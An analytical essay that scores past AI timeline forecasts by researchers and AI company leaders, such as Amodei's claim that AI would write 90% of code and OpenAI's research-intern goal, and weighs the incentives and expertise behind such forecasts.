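In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast the next five years in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, with exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The surge in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. This praise comes from a colleague, since Scott Alexander, who owns the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

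### How the team's own dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI, which they define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
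| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's earliest recorded forecast, made in 2018, was much later still, at roughly 2070. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after admitting that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. Both then pushed their forecasts later during 2025, but in November 2026 the whole team gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That moved Lifland's median about seven years earlier in ten months.

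Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, but if they use that evidence well, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Lifland's median moved earlier at every step from 2021 to April 2025, which suggests that he was slow to accept how fast AI was improving. Since then the dates have moved later and then earlier again. That pattern is more consistent with good use of evidence, but it also means that any one of the team's dates may be revised within a year.

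Some news reports misrepresented the revisions by comparing 2027, the year the team had thought most likely in 2025, with the team's later medians. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues felt somewhat more confident because three ways of running their model gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The model's biggest test came that autumn. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the team inferred from METR's report in November.

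Giving a 4% chance to something that then happens earns a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. The outcome here was itself an estimate, and METR's evidence is also consistent with a much smaller speed-up. If the estimate is right, the agreement between the three methods was poor evidence that the model was sound. In August, the team had judged research speed-up to be well behind *AI 2027*, but by November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. Either AI research sped up remarkably within those three months, or nobody could yet measure the speed-up well enough to grade a forecast by it.

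### What forecasters got right

Todd finds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. In early 2025 he also predicted that the main sources of progress, including reasoning training and agents, would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated how worried the public would be.

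Forecasters deserve less credit for being right about the economy than they would have for being right about mathematics. New technologies rarely have large economic effects within a year or two, so always predicting no change would have done equally well. That approach would also keep doing well until just before a large change arrived.

Even the AI Digest's respondents, among the most bullish people anyone has surveyed, expected little more than half of AI's actual revenue for 2025. Customers were evidently finding AI useful faster than forecasters thought they would, which doesn't fit the idea that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practice. But $30 billion is tiny beside America's annual GDP of around $30 trillion, so revenue can grow nearly fivefold in a year without visibly affecting it.

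### Were people's ranges wide enough?

A forecaster whose median estimate is wrong can still be well calibrated if the true value falls inside the stated range as often as the forecaster expects. About a third of the AI Digest's respondents gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI found that these ranges contained the true value 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue.

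On average, the ranges contained the actual outcome about 77% of the time, close to the 80% they should have. They were too narrow mainly when growth was much faster than people had seen before, which is when wide ranges are most useful. The respondents who gave ranges may also have been more careful than the rest.

Overconfidence was clearer in the Metaculus tournament. Prieto found that when the crowd was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, the true value would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

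Forecasters who build their own models have no agreed way to decide how wide their ranges should be. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead used the same model, and both gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead put the chance below 90% for every date before January 2050.

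## How accurate have the leaders of AI companies been?

Most forecasters since 2021 have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the leaders of AI companies have usually overestimated it. Most of their best-known predictions did not come true by the date they gave, though some of what they predicted happened within about a year of that date.

### Predictions that have come due

A delay ratio of 1 means a prediction came true on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as predicted. If the event hasn't happened yet, the ratio is a minimum that rises every month. The table includes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, to compare the company leaders with a leading scientist.

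| Who, and when | Original wording | Deadline | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years" | End of 2019 | DeepMind's Gato fitted most of the description in May 2022 | About 1.3 |
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | The number of US radiologists grew | At least 2, if the test is replacing them |
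| Zuckerberg, 2016 | "better than human level at all of the primary human senses" | 2021 to 2026 | Not reached for "general cognition", which he included | At least 1 to 2 |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | At least 1.5 |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents heavily, but most companies changed little | Disputed |
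| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | 3 to 6 |
| Altman, October 2025 | "by September of next year, we have an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had one | About 1 |

None of these predictions came with a probability, so we can't calculate exact Brier scores for them. Several were also less definite than people make them sound. Altman wrote "may" in January 2025 and said "plausible" that October, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was describing a goal.

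### Amodei and 90% of the code

Dario Amodei made his three-to-six-month prediction while answering a question about jobs, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that within twelve months there might be a world where "AI is writing essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he wasn't predicting that they would soon lose their jobs.

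He was talking about programming in general and didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took him to mean all code when it reviewed the prediction in September 2025. The most generous reading is that he meant code at Anthropic.

The prediction did not come true on time, even at Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, checked it a little over seven months after he made it. Redwood's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI was writing about half of the lines that the company merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all useful code, even single-use scripts, but people don't usually count those.

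Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. News reports mostly repeated the first statement.

Redwood Research relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's employees, but Anthropic's later figures fit Redwood's estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders were including scripts and experimental code when they said 90% or more. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and other software automatically generates some of the remaining code.

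According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026), 18 months after the prediction. The share may have passed 90% at any time over the summer, so the prediction probably took between 14 and 18 months to come true.

An earlier candidate is January 2026, when Anthropic put the share of Claude-written code in new versions of Claude above 90%, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with a merged share of just over 80% four months later, unless it used the broader count. Some individual engineers also reached 90% early. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that month that Claude had written all 49 code changes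 he had submitted in two days, and that an OpenAI researcher said he no longer wrote any code.

| What counts | When AI reached 90% | Wait | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | By October 2025 | 7 months | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| All of Anthropic's code, probably including scripts and experiments | By January 2026 | 10 months | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Anthropic's code contributions | By September 2026 | 18 months | 3 to 6 |
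| All software | No measurement shows that it has | Almost 21 months so far | At least 3.5 to 7 |

The third row is the fairest test if one company counts, because people usually take "the code a company writes" to mean merged code. Redwood Research reads Amodei's range as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months, which would give his missed prediction a Brier score of 0.42. In October 2025 Redwood, a critic of the prediction, expected the true wait to be nine to 15 months, which was much closer than Amodei's estimate but probably still a little short.

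If the claim covered all software, it was badly wrong. According to the website AI Productivity, AI was writing about 25% of Google's code in late 2024 and about 30% of Microsoft's in mid-2025. These are two of the world's largest software companies, so the rest of the industry would have needed very high shares to bring the total to 90% by September 2025.

These figures are now old, and the share has probably risen a lot. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. If people made as many commits as in 2025 and AI made the rest, AI would account for 13 of every 14, or 93%. But agents may save their work in very small steps, and much company software isn't on GitHub. The calculation is a reason to doubt that the industry is still near 30%, but it doesn't establish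 that it has reached 90%.

In early 2026, Amodei said in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but he called it "a very weak criterion". Harder milestones would be AI writing every line of code, then doing 90% of an engineer's job, including testing and setting up computers, and then doing the entire job.

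He is right that the criterion is weak. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of the writing. That frees 27% of their time, so they can do about 1.4 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.73), not ten times. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI really did write 90% of the code.

### Altman's agents and OpenAI's research intern

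Sam Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The second part is harder to satisfy than the first, for which one useful agent at one firm might be enough. The blog post *AI Prediction Scorecard* (Intelligibberish, 2026) gives the prediction four out of ten and concludes that it was early, not wrong. It cites findings from the research firm Gartner that 74% of companies struggled to take AI beyond trials, and that fewer than 5% of business applications had agents for specific tasks in 2025.

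Output did change at AI companies themselves. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality, but the company's output had clearly changed. As with Amodei's prediction, whether this one was right depends on whether an AI company can represent companies in general.

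Altman's prediction of an AI research intern went better. He announced the goal on a livestream in October 2025, along with a second goal of a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

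Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. The company's main statistic, which Fortune (2026) reported, is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. That measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that it doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. An agent's workday could count the same whether it produced a failed experiment or a discovery.

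In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's models had an internal 80% time horizon of only about 12 minutes in September. These are compatible because a system can complete some tasks that take people days and still fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take them half an hour. Most managers would expect an intern to be more reliable than that, so "met, by a lenient definition" seems the right grade.

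### Musk's moving year

In March 2024, Elon Musk also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Asked that May how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish. In December 2025 he predicted AGI in 2026 and AI that exceeds all humans combined in 2030, each a year later than he had said in 2024.

Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) accuses him of moving the date forward by twelve months every January. These statements show the date moving more slowly than that, from 21 months away in March 2024 to about 12 months away in December 2025. If that pattern continued, his prediction would eventually come true, but he has not explained why the first date was wrong or what he learned from it.

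He did once give a probability, a 10% chance that xAI's Grok 5 model would achieve AGI. That is much more modest than his prediction for 2026, but the two are compatible because another model could achieve AGI first.

### Legg's proto-AGI

Shane Legg's prediction is the oldest here by a company leader and the most detailed. On 31 December 2011, he wrote that he expected to see a proto-AGI, an early and limited form of AGI, within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all learned rather than programmed in, and would be able to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

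At the end of 2019, separate AI systems could do each of these things at a basic level, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. That took 10.4 years, which gives a delay ratio of 1.3.

Gato didn't process sound, so a strict grader would not count it. In March 2025 Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots built on Gemini 2.0, which takes in audio as well as text and images. Counting that model as the first full success gives a ratio of about 1.7 (13.2 ÷ 8). Someone might also have been able to build a proto-AGI by 2019 if they had tried, since the parts existed and few people were working on combining them.

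This is a good result for a forecast made before modern language models existed. Legg correctly predicted that one system would learn all these abilities, and roughly when. He had some influence over the outcome, because he co-founded the company that built both systems. In the same period, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. It didn't, so his Brier score for that forecast is 0.01, which is excellent but unremarkable.

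### One hit in five, or only slightly late?

Two published assessments of AI predictions seem to disagree. One, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), is a public scorecard that listed 11 predictions on 4 September 2026. Of the five that had settled, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's, about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Hinton's, Musk's, Amodei's and Altman's prediction about agents had all been wrong, so company leaders had none right out of three. The scorecard doesn't include OpenAI's goal of a research intern, and OpenAI announced that intern two days later.

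Todd, by contrast, judged in October that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. He found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months, a delay ratio of between one and three.

One assessment measures the hit rate, and the other measures the delay ratio, which is the actual time divided by the predicted time. If a leader predicts that five events will each happen within six months, and they take seven, nine, 12, 15 and 18 months, the hit rate is zero. But the average delay ratio is about two, so anyone who had doubled the predicted times would have been roughly right. The hit rate treats a prediction that is off by a month the same as one that is off by decades.

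A delay ratio can be calculated only after the predicted event happens, so averaging the ratios leaves out the worst failures, the predictions that may never come true. Musk's ratio is at least 1.5 so far, and its final value is unknown. Counting hits handles such cases better, but it rewards people who choose distant or easy deadlines. For example, Amodei could have had a perfect record by predicting that AI would write 90% of code by 2050.

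The choice of predictions matters at least as much as the scoring rule. AI Forecast Ledger records the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be the boldest. A leader who makes 15 modest predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, and five bold ones, each with a 10% chance, will get 12.5 of the 20 right on average, or about 63%. Counting only the five bold ones would lower that average to 10%.

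In his March 2025 talk, Amodei also said that Anthropic's models "may" reach the company's third safety level that year, meaning that they could give an unskilled person serious help with weapons such as engineered viruses. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections for that level because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The prediction was roughly right, and it was far more important than his much better-known prediction about the share of code that AI would write.

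The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is even more selective. It lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so every leader in it will always have a hit rate of zero.

Some of the ledger's individual grades are also debatable:

- Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would win gold by 2025. In his debate with Paul Christiano, who gave it 8%, he put the chance at more than 16%. He was closer than Christiano, but an event that someone considers perhaps 20% likely isn't a prediction that it will happen.
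- Hinton predicted that AI would be better than radiologists and advised people to stop training as one. The ledger grades him on whether the profession shrank. It didn't. The number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. His advice was clearly bad, but the headcount doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than people do.

Five predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. One correct prediction out of five is compatible with any true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

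Todd's conclusion also depends on which period and forecasts he chose. He looked at 18 months in which AI sped up, which favored bullish forecasts, and most of the forecasts in his review concern test scores, task lengths and revenue. Three of the ledger's four misses are about AI changing how people work. Leaders may be better at predicting what their models will be able to do than how quickly other people will use them.

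Amodei's prediction about code took three times as long to come true as his longer estimate of six months, and six times as long as his shorter estimate of three months. That is at or beyond the edge of Todd's range. Todd's rule describes leaders as a group, and it would have underestimated the delay for this prediction.

### How the leaders differ

Amodei gives probabilities more often than the others, including in two forecasts that people will be able to score. In March 2025 he was 70 or 80% confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything that people can do on a computer. In early 2026 he told Patel that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Most of his remaining doubt was about shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and about tasks whose results are hard to check.

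His off-the-cuff statements are less consistent. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he stood by his date of 2026 or 2027 for AI at that level, and he answered that it wouldn't be "that far off", according to a Versolexis transcript. He also said that AI might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, a prediction that can be checked by January 2027. When he spoke to Patel soon afterwards, his estimate for end-to-end coding was one or two years.

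Redwood Research was more worried by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's refusal to admit that his prediction about AI-written code had failed than by the failure itself. It feared that Anthropic would be equally slow to admit being wrong if powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027. But it praised him for making a short-term prediction that people could check, and criticised others for misquoting him. He had said that AI "may" write essentially all code, but many reports presented this as a firm forecast.

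Altman words his predictions in ways that make them hard to prove wrong, such as saying that an outcome "may" happen. But his goals for an AI intern and an AI researcher have firm dates. The researcher goal will be a much better test of his accuracy if OpenAI defines "legitimate AI researcher" publicly well before March 2028 and lets someone else judge whether the goal was met.

Demis Hassabis's accuracy is the hardest to judge because none of his AGI forecasts are due yet. AI Forecast Ledger lists his prediction of AGI in five to ten years as pending. We won't know whether he was right to move his range earlier until AGI arrives or his new dates pass.

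Legg's forecasts are the easiest to check. In 2011 he gave a probability distribution instead of a single year, stated the condition under which it applied, described an intermediate step in enough detail for others to judge whether it had been reached, and said he was leaving his date unchanged.

### Predictions that were too cautious

Leaders have sometimes underestimated progress too, though these mistakes rarely become well known. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, rising from $1 billion to $9–10 billion during 2025, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. At tenfold a year, annualised revenue would have reached $51–56 billion by the end of September 2026. Todd puts it at around $65 billion that month, so growth had sped up.

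Amodei also recalled that in 2019, when he first saw how much models improved as they got larger, he thought there was about a 50% chance that scaling would lead to very powerful AI. He considered this much more likely than almost anyone else did, but 50% now looks too low. People's memories of their old forecasts tend to drift toward what happened, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a prediction written down at the time would be.

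## What makes a company leader's forecast more or less believable?

Leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they also gain when people expect AGI soon. Research on expert judgement gives a reason to trust their predictions about next year's models much more than their predicted dates for AGI.

### When experts deserve trust

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of expert forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. Over about two decades, 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics gave him probabilities for future events. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no change, or a change in one direction or the other. Tetlock scored more than 80,000 of these probabilities. On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave all three outcomes equal odds, and less accurate than simple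 rules that extended recent trends.

Tetlock found that "foxes", who combined many ideas and readily changed their minds, made more accurate forecasts than "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. Experts whom the media often consulted were also more overconfident. Someone who has staked a company on one idea, such as scaling, may find it hard to think like a fox. But hedgehogs are sometimes spectacularly right, as the early believers in scaling were.

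Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire captains and others whose intuition was excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for reliable expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this practice must include immediate, accurate feedback.

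Experienced nurses meet both conditions when they sense that a newborn has a serious infection before blood tests show it. Stock pickers don't, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". That seems too strong as a general rule, since superforecasters later did well on political questions, though mostly ones with short deadlines.

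A person can be an expert at one task but not at a closely related one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. How confident people feel doesn't show which tasks they are expert at. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure.

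### Does AI forecasting meet the two conditions?

| What a leader forecasts | Regular environment? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| The next model's test scores | Fairly regular, since scores tend to follow trends in computing power and training | Yes, within months |
| How quickly customers will use AI | Less regular, since it depends on other people's habits, budgets and laws | Some, after a year or two |
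| The date of AGI | Unknown, since AGI has never arrived before | None so far |

Dario Amodei joined the field in 2014, so he has had time to learn the outcome of only one ten-year forecast. Shane Legg has kept his predicted date for more than ten years and still doesn't know whether his method works. Both have seen dozens of new models, though, and learned from each one whether their expectations were too high or too low.

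A leader's skill at near-term forecasting matters more the closer AGI is. If AGI needs only two more years of progress on abilities that developers already measure, someone who is good at predicting the next few models should also be good at predicting AGI. This skill helps much less if the last missing ability doesn't follow any measured trend.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so readers have to take less on trust when a leader publishes the calculation behind a forecast. Simple statistical rules beat expert judgement in almost all of the roughly 20 studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954. Lewis Goldberg later built a formula for each of 29 clinicians that copied how the clinician weighed patients' test results. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians on new patients, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same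 evidence.

People's estimates are less consistent than explicit calculations. For example, Amodei's estimate for end-to-end coding roughly doubled within weeks in early 2026. A leader who shows the calculation behind a forecast removes some of this inconsistency and lets others check the assumptions.

### Money, recruitment and politics

Short timelines can raise a company's value. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a dollar of profit in 2028 is worth 2.6 times as much to them today as a dollar of profit in 2038 (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). They will therefore pay more for shares if they believe AI will soon do most valuable work.

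When Anthropic went public in November, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave the total as $81.3 billion, which leaves out the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Even the lower figure beat the previous record of $75 billion, which Elon Musk's SpaceX had set in June.

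In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against relying on Amodei's judgement about how fast AI should advance. While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, his company was leading the race, preparing its share sale and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A market that size, about equal to America's annual GDP, is hard to imagine without AI that can do a large share of human work.

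Forecasts can also help with hiring, since ambitious researchers want to be where AGI will happen. Applicants then have a reason to repeat what the company believes. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some candidates name such a practice only to fit in, which gives other companies a false impression of how much it matters. The same could happen with timelines. A leader who hears every new recruit predict AGI by 2028 may only be hearing the company's own forecast repeated.

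Leaders also use forecasts to influence laws. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argued in June that AI could become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if its scaling laws held for another year or two, whereas Congress can take several years to act. Amodei's case for urgent legislation would be much weaker if he expected such AI in 2045. He acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", which means getting regulators to serve the industry they oversee.

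### Selection

Even honest leaders may give dates that are too early, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join AI companies. Amodei says he entered the field because the progress he had seen convinced him that AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research.

Suppose 1,000 researchers all have the same evidence, and 200 of them expect AGI within five years. Half of those 200 join leading AI companies, but only 10% of the other 800 do. The companies then employ 100 people who expect AGI within five years and 80 who don't. About 56% of their staff hold that view, compared with 20% of the whole group, even though nobody has exaggerated or learned anything from working there.

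Company leaders are also selected for past success. Amodei and Sam Altman are famous partly because they bet on scaling early and it worked. If it had failed, different people would be running the leading companies, and journalists would be asking them about AGI. Being right about scaling is evidence of good judgement, but weaker evidence than if someone had picked these leaders at random in 2019 and then followed their forecasts.

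### What leaders know that others don't

Leaders see models before the public does, as well as how much their researchers use AI and which experiments have failed. Sarma and colleagues say the companies own the most informative data on how much AI helps with AI research, such as internal measures of productivity.

Company leaders can learn of progress before public evidence of it appears. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. About eight weeks later, METR's outside check on Anthropic came out and supported the claim that progress had sped up.

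But such a lead helps more with near-term forecasts than with distant ones. If a company's unreleased models are six months ahead of its public ones, its leader knows in June what everyone else will learn in December. That helps a lot in predicting the following spring, but only a little in predicting 2035.

Insiders can also misread what they see. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. But it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even on their own work.

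Company leaders also decide how many chips to buy and when to start training, so they have a better idea than outsiders of when the next model will appear. They have much less control over whether the model will have the abilities they want, and almost none over how quickly other companies will put it to use.

### Reasons for leaders to be cautious

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) for its first public share sale under the Securities Act of 1933. That law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements of important facts in such a filing, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The usual legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover a company's first public share sale, so a rash prediction in the filing carries much more legal risk than one made on a podcast.

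Lawyers respond to this risk by warning about almost everything. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They fill 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, or at most 15%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed Amodei's reputation as a risk. Warnings like these protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what its leaders think is likely.

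Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company plays down the dangers of AI and tries to sound like a normal business. But he also reads its core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. So its leaders gave investors much the same account of self-improving AI that they give in public, although the plan doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

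Alarming forecasts can also create legal trouble. In September, Ortutay reports, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If one of Anthropic's models did serious damage, the company would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. Amodei wants new AI laws to keep companies' existing liability for carelessness, so he isn't trying to escape this risk.

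Prominent sceptics have incentives too. Yann LeCun is developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. A commentator whom journalists call for a sceptical quote may lose that role by changing sides. Far less money is at stake than in Anthropic's share sale, but a reputation can matter a lot to someone who makes a living from it. Tetlock's finding that media favourites are overconfident applies to both sceptics and company leaders.

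### What costly actions can show

A leader's actions can be better evidence than their words because insincere leaders are less willing to make the sacrifices that acting on a forecast requires. But an action supports a particular AGI date only if it would make less sense for a leader who expected a different one.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic clearly expects its revenue to grow several times over, but it could achieve that by selling very useful AI that falls short of AGI.

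Spending this much can make sense even if a company's leaders don't think AGI is likely soon. If they see a 10% chance of AGI within a few years and expect to earn $10 trillion if it arrives, the average gain is $1 trillion, so spending $800 billion is worthwhile even if the company earns nothing otherwise. Leaders also risk less of their own money than the total suggests, because much of it comes from investors and customers.

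Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a robust signal, meaning that it is consistent and fairly independent of other signals, not that it accurately predicts a date. They also warn that markets can be irrational.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a different kind of evidence, because the company gave something up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

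There are several reasons to doubt that the delay cost much:

- Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. One replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.
- The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, so it had already raised its money.
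- Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

The AI Futures Project also thinks the delay will have little effect on safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. That is about 6% of the 42-day wait, because research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The group wants a much longer industry-wide pause, which gives it some reason to present this one as inadequate.

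Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about four weeks later. A two-week wait for every model therefore has a larger effect than a single six-week delay.

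Anthropic could still lose customers to a rival by releasing a product six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only two days. Mowshowitz had also concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, which makes the delay more surprising and therefore more informative.

The delay is modest evidence that Amodei sincerely believes the next models will be dangerous or worth stealing. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because better security would make sense whether he expected AGI in 2027 or 2032.

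### Do people in industry expect AGI sooner?

Working in the industry doesn't seem to strongly bias people's forecasts toward faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, and where they didn't, experts tended to expect more progress.

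Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together on how much AI will matter by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to rate its likely impact on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

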